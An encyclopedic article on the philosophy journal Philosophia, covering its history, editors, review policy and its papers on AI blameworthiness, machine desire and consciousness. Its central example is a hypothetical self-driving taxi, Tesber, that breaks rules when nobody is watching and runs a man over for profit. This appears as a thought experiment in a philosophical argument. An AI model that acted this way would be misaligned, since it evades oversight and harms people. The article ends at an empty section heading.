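# Philosophia, the philosophy journal founded in Israel, and its papers on AI moral status and agency

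## The journal's history, its editors and what it accepts

*Philosophia* is an academic journal of philosophy. Asa Kasher and Alex Blum founded it in Israel in 1971, and Springer now publishes it. It accepts papers from nearly every branch of philosophy, and a recent issue may cover both the metaphysics of musical works and the ethics of climate change. Papers on artificial intelligence make up a small part of the journal. Its subtitle was "Philosophical Quarterly of Israel" for half a century and has been "A Global Journal of Philosophy" since 2023. Its ISSN is 0048-3893 in print and 1574-9274 online, which distinguishes it from several periodicals with similar names, including *Philosophies*, *philoSOPHIA* and *Philosophia Mathematica*.

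### Founding and publishers

Both founders taught at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. Blum, a logician with a doctorate from New York University, had arrived there in 1968. Kasher, a philosopher of language, held posts at Bar-Ilan and Tel Aviv University and completed his doctorate the year the journal began. His early publications include a co-written chapter on syntactic complexity for a book on machine translation and a survey of data retrieval by computer.

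In a retrospective for volume 50, Kasher wrote that he and Blum had founded the journal to support high-level research and to mark the fact that a young country had an active philosophical community. The second aim explains the old subtitle, but the journal took papers from all parts of the world.

Accounts of Philosophia's founding date differ slightly, but 1971 is the best supported. The library record in Finna's *Philosophia* lists a double issue in January 1971 as the first, and Bar-Ilan University's *Alex Blum*, a page with Blum's own list of his work, dates volume I to the same year. Kasher lists himself as editor from 1970 in *Curriculum Vitae*, which fits, since an editor with an issue due in January would have been at work the year before. Mitchell Green, the present editor, gave 1972 in a comment on *Philosophia's Outstanding Referee Award* (2026), a post on the philosophy news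 site Daily Nous. Blum edited the first five volumes with Kasher, up to 1976, and sat on the editorial board until 2023. Kasher remained editor for some fifty years.

Bar-Ilan's philosophy department did much of the journal's practical work. According to the journal's old home page, which dates from when authors sent in diskettes, Kasher edited Philosophia in cooperation with the department. Subscriptions ($21 a year for individuals, $28 for institutions) and advertising went through the department's address, and authors could write to Kasher there or at Tel Aviv. The page also lists thirteen international consulting editors, including the well-known analytic philosophers Saul Kripke, Donald Davidson and P.F. Strawson. Over the years the journal published work by W.V.O. Quine, A.J. Ayer, Gilbert Ryle and Peter Singer.

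Sudoc, the French union catalogue, lists Israel Universities Press in Jerusalem as the journal's first publisher and 2006 as the start of Springer's series. The Finna catalogue lists the Bar-Ilan department as publisher from 1973 at the latest until 2005. Together, the two records date Springer's takeover to the turn of 2005 to 2006. Kasher remained editor-in-chief under the new publisher.

A public dispute over refereeing broke out in Kasher's last year in the post. The journal had published an article by Kevin MacDonald on "Jewish influence", part of an exchange with Nathan Cofnas. Moti Mizrahi, an associate editor, resigned in January 2022. The Algemeiner's *Israeli philosophy journal scolded for legitimizing notorious white supremacist by publishing article* (2022) reported that Mizrahi had played no part in the decision and that Kasher had handled the paper from submission to publication.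 Critics also objected to one of the referees Kasher had picked. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy Journal Hosts Debate on “Jewish Influence”*, Springer replied that it had passed all concerns on to him and could not comment on specifics about reviewers. By mid-2022 Kasher had retracted the article, after a second round of peer review found that it lacked a consistent methodology, was poorly sourced, and made comparative claims without supporting data. MacDonald did not agree to the retraction.

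The affair bears on how much a reader should infer from a paper having passed review, though it has nothing to do with AI. Blind refereeing depends on who chooses the referees, and in this case one person chose them.

### The change of 2023

Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, succeeded Kasher. Green says he became editor in 2022, and the first volume under his name is volume 51 (2023). He brought in six associate editors: Santiago Amaya (Universidad de los Andes, Colombia), Emma Gordon (Glasgow), Polycarp Ikuenobe (Kent State), Jan G. Michel (Düsseldorf), Linda Radzik (Texas A&M) and Iris Vidmar Jovanović (Rijeka). The same six were still listed on the journal's Springer page in 2024, and Green was still editor-in-chief in February 2026.

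The journal adopted its new subtitle when the new team took over. Green explained the change in the editorial that opened volume 51 and, more briefly, in his comment on Daily Nous. Neither he nor any of the associate editors was professionally based in Israel, so the old subtitle no longer fit well. He also thought that the standing of Israeli philosophy was no longer in question, and that one of the founders' two aims had in effect been met. Finally, he wanted scholars everywhere, including those in the Global South, to know from the title that the journal would welcome their work. He was pleased that many submissions already came from outside the countries that dominate philosophy in English. The timing might lead readers to connect the change with the dispute of 2022, but he didn't mention the dispute in either explanation.

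The University of Connecticut announced in *Mitch Green*, its notice of the appointment, that the journal had gone from four issues a year to five because it was receiving more good submissions. The editors would continue to commission "author-meets-critics" symposia, in which several philosophers comment on a new book and its author replies. From 2023 they would also commission state-of-the-art essays, which survey a topic for readers who do not work on it. The editors could in principle use either format to commission work on AI.

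So far the symposia have mostly been on topics other than AI. In 2025 the first three issues of volume 53 had one each, on Karen Simecek's book about lyric poetry, Michael Pelczar's *Phenomenalism* and John Lemos's *Free Will's Value*. Lemos's book is the closest to questions about machine agency, since it concerns free will and criminal justice. Its critics in the symposium included Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, as Philosophia (2025) announced on Bluesky.

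Green opened that volume with a five-page editor's letter. The first issue's contents list in KB, the catalogue of the Dutch national library, has 28 items, including the letter and six pieces from the Simecek symposium. The papers cover topics such as scepticism, shadows, compromise, climate refugees and the farming of animals in extreme poverty. No title mentions artificial intelligence, machines or robots. One issue is a small sample, but it suggests that *Philosophia* covers much more than AI.

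### What the journal accepts

Philosophia uses double-blind review, in which the author and the referees do not learn each other's identities. In its *Aims and scope*, the journal asks authors to put their names on a separate page and to remove or blank out any citation that would identify them.

In 2024, Philosophia's Springer page listed a median of 11 days from submission to first decision and a 2022 impact factor of 0.5. Referees in philosophy seldom report within 11 days, so a large share of those first decisions are probably rejections by the editors before any referee has seen the paper. Since 2024, Green's team has given an annual award to one outstanding referee, with $500 and a year's free access to the journal. The 2025 winner was Julian Kiverstein, a neurophilosopher at the University of Amsterdam who had commented on several drafts of a single submission, and the 2026 winner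 was Elizabeth Schechter of the University of Maryland.

The journal welcomes work in ethics, epistemology, metaphysics, aesthetics, political philosophy and the philosophies of mind, language and science. It also encourages work in a number of emerging areas, including philosophy of technology. A paper on AI fits most obviously there, though one on machine consciousness could equally be submitted as philosophy of mind. Contributions may be full papers, surveys or short discussion notes, and they should be accessible to a broad philosophical readership.

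When Green took over, he excluded two kinds of paper from 2023 onward: highly technical papers and those concerned mainly with interpreting the history of philosophy. The history exclusion has a modest effect on papers about AI. An essay on what Alan Turing meant by his imitation game would presumably be excluded, but an essay that used the game to argue for or against machine thought would be eligible.

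The bar on technical work matters more. It would seem to rule out a proof about a learning algorithm, or an argument that depends on the details of how one model works. That leaves papers that apply existing philosophical questions to machines, as the journal's paper on blameworthy AI does with blame. Green said the bar was meant to keep the journal accessible and reflected the limits of the editors' own expertise. The journal is therefore likely to test the philosophy in its AI papers harder than their account of the technology.

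The journal also asks for clarity and responsibility in writing, a rule Green took over from Kasher. Clarity means using literal, direct language and explaining any jargon so that an astute outsider could follow it. Responsibility means openly stating one's assumptions, conclusions and reasoning. This helps with a subject like AI, where disagreements often depend on an assumption that one side has left unstated, such as what a desire is or what consciousness requires.

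A paper on artificial minds in a general journal such as *Philosophia* has to persuade philosophers who may never have thought about the subject, whereas readers of a specialist journal such as *Minds and Machines* already know the debates. Two of *Philosophia*'s editors, Green and Michel, have also published in *Minds and Machines*. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) describes what artificial speakers can do without attributing intentions to them.

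### Five concepts the papers rely on

The journal's papers on AI use a few concepts that are easy to confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a hospital care robot lifts a woman out of bed, miscalculates her weight and drops her, breaking her hip. A porter who sees this loses his temper and kicks the robot down a flight of stairs.

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. The woman has moral status. The robot matters to the hospital that paid for it, as the lift does, but that is different from mattering for its own sake.

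A *moral patient* is a being with moral status, which can be wronged. The term isn't medical, so the porter is as much a moral patient as the woman with the broken hip. The porter has damaged expensive property and perhaps wronged its owner, and if the robot is a moral patient, he has wronged the robot too.

A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for its actions. Harming the woman doesn't by itself make the robot a moral agent, since a falling ceiling tile could also have broken her hip. If the robot is not a moral agent, any responsibility for the fall lies with people, such as the engineers who built it or the managers who put it on the ward. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. It is much less clear whether a machine could be an agent without being a patient.

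*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. The robot's cameras register the woman's face, and its software picks her out from the other people on the ward. All of that might happen without any experience, or there might be something it is like for the robot to see her.

*Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, relief or pleasure. A sentient robot would be phenomenally conscious, but a phenomenally conscious robot might not be sentient. We can at least imagine a robot that has visual experiences but never feels anything as good or bad. It would see the stairs going past as it fell, but it wouldn't mind. Philosophers disagree about whether the porter could wrong a robot like that.

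## Whether an AI system can be blameworthy

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (*Philosophia*, 2024, issue 4) that a machine that causes harm can sometimes be blameworthy itself. Most people would instead blame the humans behind the machine, as with the hospital robot in the example above that drops its patient. The three philosophers admit that their claim is surprising, but it is less so because they use "blame" in a minimal sense.

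### Two senses of responsibility

Philosophers distinguish several ways of being responsible for an act. In the *attributability* sense, an act reflects on the agent because it expresses the agent's attitudes. In the *accountability* sense, others may make demands of the agent and impose sanctions if it fails to meet them. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that AI can be responsible in the attributability sense.

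They illustrate attributability blame with two women who step on your foot. Abegail was pushed, while Babila wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but only Babila's act shows something morally relevant about her. It is fitting to think her cruel and to disapprove of what she did, and on this account attributability blame involves nothing more. It needs no anger or resentment, and it doesn't imply that Babila deserves punishment or even owes you an explanation.

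Some philosophers, including Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, hold that attributability is the only kind of responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues assume that it is one kind among several. They need this assumption because without it, a blameworthy machine would be blameworthy in every sense, which they concede would be hard to believe.

The choice of sense also limits how much the paper contributes to the debate about "responsibility gaps". A gap is supposed to open when a system acts so independently that neither its designers nor its users had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for the harm, and the system can't be responsible either. If a machine is blameworthy only in the attributability sense, that doesn't settle whom to punish, but it may address the worry that nobody is responsible in any important sense. The paper's account is also compatible with the designers or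 users being blameworthy alongside the machine.

### The argument

Attributability depends on *quality of will*, the good will, ill will or indifference that an agent's behaviour shows. The idea goes back to P.F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Applying it to machines requires an account of what good and ill will are.

Altehenger and colleagues take their account of caring from *In Praise of Desire* (2014) by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. For Arpaly and Schroeder, caring about something means having an intrinsic desire for it, or wanting it for its own sake. An agent shows good will by acting on an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, and ill will by acting on one for what is wrong or bad. Indifference is the lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good. Altehenger and colleagues set aside accounts from other philosophers that explain caring through emotions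 or judgements about right and wrong, because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make moral judgements.

Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act, in the attributability sense, if an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad explains the act, or if the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good explains it.
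2. Some AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Such a system can lack an intrinsic desire for something right or good, such as a desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of that desire can explain why the system causes harm.
5. Therefore some AI systems can be blameworthy, in the attributability sense, for harm they cause.

The desire in premise 1 need only be for part of what is right, such as telling the truth or relieving suffering. If utilitarianism were true, a desire for the "complete" right would be a desire to maximise happiness, which few people have.

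Altehenger and colleagues apply their conclusion to what they call "realistic" AI systems, meaning those that already exist or very probably will soon. These include self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons, but not human-like androids such as Data from *Star Trek*. The paper's main example is invented, however, and it doesn't identify any actual machine as blameworthy.

### What a machine needs in order to want something

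Philosophers disagree about what desires are, so Altehenger and colleagues test premise 2 against four theories.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. A self-driving taxi that reliably takes whatever action it represents as most profitable would seem to have an intrinsic desire for profit. Altehenger and colleagues reject the objection that the taxi's representations aren't beliefs because real beliefs help produce speech. By that test, they argue, infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia would also lack desires.

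On a related theory, a desire is an internal state whose *function* is to cause such behaviour. In animals, these functions come from evolution or learning. A machine did not evolve, but its states can get their functions from its own learning or its designers' intentions.

The third theory matters most here because it is Arpaly and Schroeder's own. On this theory, an intrinsic desire is a feature of a system that learns from reward. In the paper's example, a man called Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes a positive learning signal in his brain more likely. The signal strengthens the link between her step and his, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On this theory, Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him because his learning system treats smiles as reward. Reinforcement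 learning in machines has the same structure, so a game-playing program that strengthens whatever behaviour earned good feedback from a human player would intrinsically desire good feedback.

Some machines learn by reinforcement during training and then stop learning before anyone uses them. Such a machine would have no working reward system when it caused harm, so under the reward theory it arguably wouldn't have desires at that moment. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a taxi that uses reinforcement learning to become more efficient. For a machine that no longer learns, premise 2 would have to rest on one of the two functionalist theories.

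The fourth theory, the least favourable to machines, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at getting it or displeasure at missing it. Such feelings seem to require phenomenal consciousness. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties consciousness depends on, so nobody can rule out that a realistic AI system has them. This result is much weaker than the other three because it shows only that we don't know whether machines have desires in this sense, which isn't enough to support premise 2.

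If a machine can have desires, it has a mind in a minimal sense. The paper doesn't claim that it would also have self-awareness, emotions or a human range of thoughts.

### A taxi runs a man over

The paper's main case begins with a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he is driving down a long, narrow lane when he sees a man lying in the road. Travis can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Travis is ruthless and selfish, and it is fitting to disapprove of what he does.

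Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually serves this goal, but that breaking them is more efficient when nobody is watching. It detects the man in the lane, registers that the passengers aren't paying attention, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

Under the reward theory, Tesber has an intrinsic desire for profit because its learning mechanism treats profit as reward. This is its only intrinsic desire on the road, so it has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. These claims support premises 2 and 3.

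Premise 4 is harder, because an absence doesn't always explain what follows. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, we can say that the crops failed because the rains didn't come. It would be absurd to say that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. The rains, unlike the aliens, could easily have come. An absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing would have made a difference in a "nearby" possible world, meaning one that could easily have been actual.

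Tesber passes this test. Its designers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one through learning in a different environment. If that desire had been strong enough, Tesber would have stopped. The missing desire therefore explains the death, and Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense.

The same test shows when a death would be a mere malfunction. If Tesber's camera had failed to detect the man, or its brakes had failed, it would have hit him however strongly it desired to avoid killing people, so its lack of that desire would not explain his death. Tesber would then be in Abegail's position. So would the hospital robot, if it dropped the woman only because it miscalculated her weight. The robot would be blameworthy only if it registered that the lift was dangerous and went ahead anyway, perhaps because its only aim was to finish its round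 quickly.

The paper's distinction between blame and malfunction differs from an engineer's. Suppose Tesber's programmers meant to give it a desire to avoid killing people, but a typing error left it out. An engineer would call the resulting death a malfunction. On the paper's account, Tesber would still be blameworthy, because blame depends on which desires a machine has when it acts, regardless of how it came to have them.

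The account also allows for good will and ill will. A healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows good will. A combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, shows ill will.

### Objections and replies

Toddlers, dogs and rattlesnakes seem to have intrinsic desires, and they lack desires for what is right. If that makes Tesber blameworthy, they seem blameworthy too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents a toddler or a dog from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. There is no nearby world in which it has one, so the lack doesn't explain its behaviour. They add that even if this reply fails, calling a toddler blameworthy in the attributability sense would be less shocking than it sounds.

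The first reply oddly implies that Tesber is open to blame partly because its designers could easily have changed it, while a taxi too simple to have such a desire would escape blame. The reply may also exempt some psychopaths, if biology fixes their indifference as firmly as a dog's. Yet in defending the verdict on Travis, the paper cites philosophers who hold that psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense.

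Another objection is that the conclusion is so counterintuitive that one of the premises must be false. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a false premise would be worth knowing about, since it would refute either a serious theory of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire. They also think the conclusion is much less counterintuitive once people realise that it doesn't license punishment.

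Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä made the objection about control in 2019. They argued that robots resemble people whom someone else has manipulated, because engineers give robots their goals and values, and so robots aren't responsible for acting on them. Altehenger and colleagues reply that debates about manipulation usually concern whether someone *deserves* harmful blame, and they make no claim about that. If the objection is about attributability, they think it fails. Suppose Travis is ruthless because of a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain. It might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. This reply is convincing for attributability, but only because the paper's notion of blame is so undemanding.

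Consciousness gets much less attention. Apart from the discussion of desire as feeling, it comes up in a footnote on Carissa Véliz, who argued in 2021 that algorithms lack desires and quality of will because they aren't sentient. Altehenger and colleagues disagree but say they lack the space to engage with her position in detail. Their account of desire indirectly answers her, since three of their four theories allow desire without feeling. It doesn't address the possibility that a being needs feelings to be blameworthy even if it can have desires without them.

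The paper also doesn't treat moral understanding as a separate objection. Its theory implies that an agent can be blameworthy without thinking about right and wrong, because lacking a desire is enough. By contrast, Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) that moral responsibility requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. On that view, Tesber could freely choose whether to run the man over or stop, and still not be responsible.

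These last two objections concern premise 1, which the argument depends on most. Altehenger and colleagues argue for the other premises, but they presuppose this one and admit that they can't fully defend it. It is also the premise that moves from a description of a machine's goals to a moral judgement. The comparison with Travis makes it look plausible, but Travis is presumably conscious and knows that killing is wrong. If our judgement of him depends on either fact, it doesn't carry over to Tesber.

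### The case that current machines aren't agents

Some philosophers had already rejected attributability for AI. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that we are right to take an "objective attitude" towards AI systems, which roughly means managing them as things instead of holding them responsible as people, and that this applies to attributability as much as to accountability. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) briefly remarks that attributability doesn't seem to apply to AI, because it involves evaluating an agent's character. Altehenger and colleagues would presumably answer that a stable set of desires is enough of a character for words like "ruthless" to apply.

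Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a more thorough opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They don't cite the *Philosophia* paper, but if they are right, premise 2 is false for current systems.

They start with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive. They regard this as the most basic form of agency and argue that current AI systems lack even that. A reinforcement learner may seem to pursue a goal, but its designers specified the goal in advance and it can only optimise within those limits. It also has no body whose survival depends on how it deals with the world. On this view, Tesber's "desire" for profit is only a description of what its makers built it to do.

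An autonomous agent must also be able to reflect on its values and revise them. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically examine. On the standard view they describe, moral agency requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral concepts. A bear that steals food from campers acts with a purpose but isn't to blame, because it doesn't understand that stealing is wrong. As the paper describes it, Tesber doesn't understand right and wrong either.

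Formosa and colleagues were writing in early 2025, and their description of language models as only reacting to prompts no longer fits the most capable systems. The point about built-in goals doesn't depend on the date, but it applies equally to a bacterium, which didn't choose its goals either. Evolution set them as firmly as any programmer could. Altehenger and colleagues make a similar point about people, who start life with inborn desires and acquire others by learning. The remaining claim is that a real agent's goals must serve its own survival, as the bacterium's do and Tesber's don't. That would be a demanding condition on desire, since people often want things that do nothing to keep them alive.

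The two sides differ less over consciousness than over ethical reasoning. Formosa and colleagues leave open that a future machine without consciousness could be a limited moral agent, provided it could identify moral considerations and weigh them against each other in a wide range of new situations. On their view, a machine would come closer to moral agency by getting better at ethical reasoning. According to the *Philosophia* paper, a machine can be blameworthy without any capacity for ethical reasoning.

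### Whether blaming a machine is useful

Two of the three authors, Altehenger and Menges, have also defended a claim that doesn't depend on premise 1. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, they ask what blame does for us and whether blaming a machine would do the same. They use a broader notion of blame here, which includes anger and resentment.

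They don't think retribution is a good reason to blame a machine, because they doubt both that harming the guilty is good in itself and that blame could harm an AI system. Blame might change a machine's behaviour if the machine could learn from it, or if complaints led a supervisor to reprogram it. A well-designed machine would in one respect be easier to correct than a person, because it wouldn't respond by blaming someone else.

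Other functions of blame don't require a response from its target. People still condemn American slaveholders and German Nazis who died long ago. In doing so, they protest against what happened, show others their values and start conversations about right and wrong. Blaming a self-driving car that puts speed before pedestrians' safety could do the same. Blame can also help people manage their relationships with organisations, as when donors give less to a charity that has misused their money. Altehenger and Menges think users could adjust how far they rely on an AI system in a similar way.

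They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. This could hold even if no machine is ever blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is usually unfair because it hurts them, and if blame can't hurt a machine, that objection doesn't apply.

This seems to make the *Philosophia* paper unnecessary, since blame could be justified even if its target isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a response can be useful without fitting its object, as when someone is amused by a joke that isn't funny. To know whether blaming Tesber is fitting as well as useful, we need to know whether Tesber is blameworthy.

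The main practical danger is that blaming machines may let people escape blame. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that companies with their own interests built it, and makes it easier for them to avoid responsibility. Altehenger and Menges share this concern and accept that it will sometimes be a reason to blame only the designer or the company. In other cases, they say, no person will be blameworthy, or the blameworthy person will be out of reach when a victim needs someone to show solidarity at once. The practical value of blaming machines depends heavily on how often such cases arise, which they don't say.

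## What the journal's papers say about machine consciousness, moral status, language models and AI risk

Altehenger and colleagues were able to argue that a machine is blameworthy without settling whether it is conscious. Consciousness is harder to set aside in questions of moral status, since many philosophers think that nobody can wrong a being that has no experiences. *Philosophia*'s recent papers on consciousness are mostly about humans and other animals, but several bear on what a machine would need to have experiences.

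### Consciousness in degrees

One of the newest papers is Walter Veit's *Valence, mirror self-recognition, and the gradualist evolution of consciousness* (2026). Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, had already written for the journal about the aims of his book on animal consciousness. He complained that researchers had mostly developed theories and tests of *human* consciousness, and he wanted the book to draw attention to creatures only distantly related to us and to what their experience might be like.

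Veit is a gradualist who regards consciousness as an evolved trait, and so expects it to vary as much as other biological traits do. On this view, asking whether an animal is conscious is a bit like asking whether it has good senses without saying which sense. Veit draws on a scheme by Jonathan Birch and colleagues, in which animals' experience may differ along five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation, unity at a single time, continuity over time, and awareness of oneself. For example, an animal might see in great detail but have little awareness of itself, or feel intense pain but have experiences that are only loosely connected from one moment to the next.

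Few people would deny that some conscious animals have richer experiences than others. Gradualists make a more controversial claim when they also deny that there is a sharp line between having no experience and having some. Such a line seems hard to avoid, because even the faintest feeling is an experience. But eyes and lungs evolved through many intermediate forms, so it would be odd if consciousness had appeared all at once.

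*Valence* is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Burning your hand has negative valence, and taking a warm bath has positive valence for most people. Veit thinks valence is the core of consciousness and evolved first, and he treats sensory experience and self-awareness as less basic. On his view, the robot that sees the stairs going past but doesn't mind falling would be very strange, because it would have one of the later additions to consciousness without the part that came first in animals.

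His argument about the origin of consciousness runs roughly as follows:

1. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals came to have many more ways of acting, and so faced much harder choices.
2. To choose well, an animal had to compare very different things, such as getting a meal and the risk of becoming one. It needed a common currency in which to value them.
3. Feelings of pleasure and displeasure evolved to serve as that currency.
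4. Therefore consciousness first evolved as experience with valence.

In *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, a reply to Veit in *Philosophia*, the University of Lisbon philosopher Jeremy Pober disputes premise 3. He accepts that Cambrian animals plausibly needed a common currency, but denies that this need was likely to produce feelings, because other processes can also provide a common currency.

One of these is unconscious affect, which changes how attractive an option is to a person without changing how they feel. In an experiment published in 2005, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed thirsty people smiling or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those who saw the smiling faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, though they reported no change in how they felt. The other is reward learning, which also made Louis respond to Ella's smile. A reward system can strengthen one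 response and weaken another whether or not the animal enjoys anything.

Veit could answer that unconscious affect in humans is weak evidence about the Cambrian, because we already have a system of conscious feelings and unconscious affect may be a by-product of it. He could add that evolution doesn't always find the simplest solution. Reward learning is a harder objection to answer. Reinforcement-learning programs score very different outcomes on a single scale and choose between them, and we have no obvious reason to think that they feel anything. If a common currency can work without feelings, the need for one doesn't explain why feelings evolved. Veit would have to show that feelings worked better than the alternatives, or that the alternatives weren't available to early animals.

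The same question arises for Tesber, the self-driving taxi, whose common currency is profit. If having any common currency of value were enough for valence, Tesber would be sentient and so, on many views, a moral patient. Veit's argument doesn't commit him to this, because it concerns the solution evolution found, not every possible solution. But anyone extending the argument from animals to machines would first have to respond to Pober.

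### What the mirror test can show

In the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup devised for chimpanzees in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal's face where the animal can't see it directly, then gives it a mirror. The animal passes if it uses its reflection to find and touch the mark on its own face. Researchers have often treated the result as a way to tell conscious species from non-conscious ones. Schilhab (2017) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Mirror self-recognition* that they still disagree about the test's method and the theory behind it.

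Passing the mirror test is good evidence that an animal connects the reflection with its own body. Failing is much harder to interpret. The animal may rely more on smell than sight, or it may notice the mark and not care. Even if it can't recognise itself, it may have many other experiences. A dog that ignores its reflection still yelps when someone steps on its paw. If Veit is right that valence is more basic than self-awareness, the mirror test is the wrong test for consciousness, and using it as one would exclude many animals that can suffer.

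With machines, the bigger danger is a false positive. An engineer could program a robot to pass the mirror test by comparing the movements in the mirror with the commands it sends to its arms, identifying the reflection as its own, and reaching for any spot that doesn't match a stored image of its face. This would show that the robot has a usable model of its body, which the engineer already knew, but not whether it has any subjective experience. A chimpanzee's success is more informative because chimpanzees are our close relatives, and their brains are similar enough to ours that they may well be doing a similar thing in a similar way.

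### Living things and programs

According to Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*, Veit's paper cites *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and doubts that computation alone is enough for it. He therefore thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, but that conscious AI becomes more realistic as machines grow more like brains or living things.

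Veit and Seth both connect consciousness with life, but a theory of how consciousness arose doesn't necessarily explain what it requires. Hearts evolved in living bodies, yet a metal pump can also move blood. Ruling out conscious computers requires the further claim that being alive contributes something a program can't, and Seth makes such a claim.

The opposite view has been common in philosophy since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam proposed *machine functionalism*. On this view, a mental state is like a state of a computer program, defined by how it responds to inputs, what outputs it produces and which other states it leads to. For example, if a ticket costs two coins and somebody has put one in a ticket machine, the machine is in a state we could call "waiting for one more coin". Another coin will make it print a ticket and return to its starting state. Anything that would respond to a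 coin in this way is in that state, whether it is made of gears or microchips. If pain is also a state of this kind, though a far more complicated one, then silicon could have it, just as nerve cells can.

Strahinja Đorđević and Goran Ružić discuss machine functionalism in *The Analysis and Reexamination of Functionalism from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, which the article index X-MOL lists among *Philosophia*'s papers for February 2024. Machine functionalism holds that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. Đorđević and Ružić start from the idea that this theory is largely consistent with the principles behind *strong AI*, the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. They then consider a counter-argument that they find convincing.

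John Searle gave strong AI its name and attacked it in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He follows a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back, and his answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do. Many functionalists replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

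When Searle was writing, no computer could hold such a conversation. Language models now can, in Chinese and many other languages. This makes the question more pressing but doesn't answer it, because Searle already assumed that the room's answers would be perfect. Neither a machine's fluency nor the fact that it only follows rules can settle the dispute between Searle and the functionalists.

Experts have become more open to the possibility of conscious machines, however, and Eric Schwitzgebel collects some examples in *AI and Consciousness*. In 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. That year a group of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, found that on a wide range of mainstream theories there were "no obvious technological barriers" to building conscious AI. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already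 conscious. Schwitzgebel calls the appeal to such views a sociological argument, because it draws on what prominent people believe and not on their reasons. The group's finding also depends on functionalism, its working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which Seth rejects.

### Whether a program's description could settle the matter

*Philosophia* also published a symposium in 2024 on Torin Alter's book *The Matter of Consciousness*. The contributors discuss human experience, but the topic is also relevant to functionalism. Alter defends Frank Jackson's *knowledge argument*, in which a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and the brain. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she learns what it is like to see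 red. If she already knew all the physical facts, then some facts about experience aren't physical.

In her comment, Barbara Montero calls it surprising that Alter thinks the argument succeeds, since most philosophers reject it and Jackson himself has changed his mind. One common response is that Mary gains only an ability, such as the ability to recognise and imagine red things. Another is that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like someone who knew all about the morning star and then discovered that it was the evening star. Robert Howell is more favourable to the book and thinks the argument has an undeservedly bad reputation in some circles.

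Mary's case can be adapted to machines by supposing that she knows every line of a robot's code and can predict everything it will do. If the knowledge argument works for brains, it should work here too, so Mary still wouldn't know what it is like to be the robot, if it is like anything. That would be a problem for machine functionalism, which implies that a full description of the program leaves out nothing about the mind. It wouldn't show that the robot has no experiences, because people experience seeing red even though Mary's brain science doesn't tell her what that is like.

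Alter thinks that the knowledge argument leads to *Russellian monism*. On this view, physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and consciousness comes from those hidden natures. Two machines could run the same program on different hardware and differ in what they experience, or one of them might experience nothing. A Russellian monist would therefore want to know what a machine is made of as well as what it computes. Seth would also ask about the material, but because he thinks the important thing about our bodies is that they are alive.

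## How often the journal's AI papers are cited

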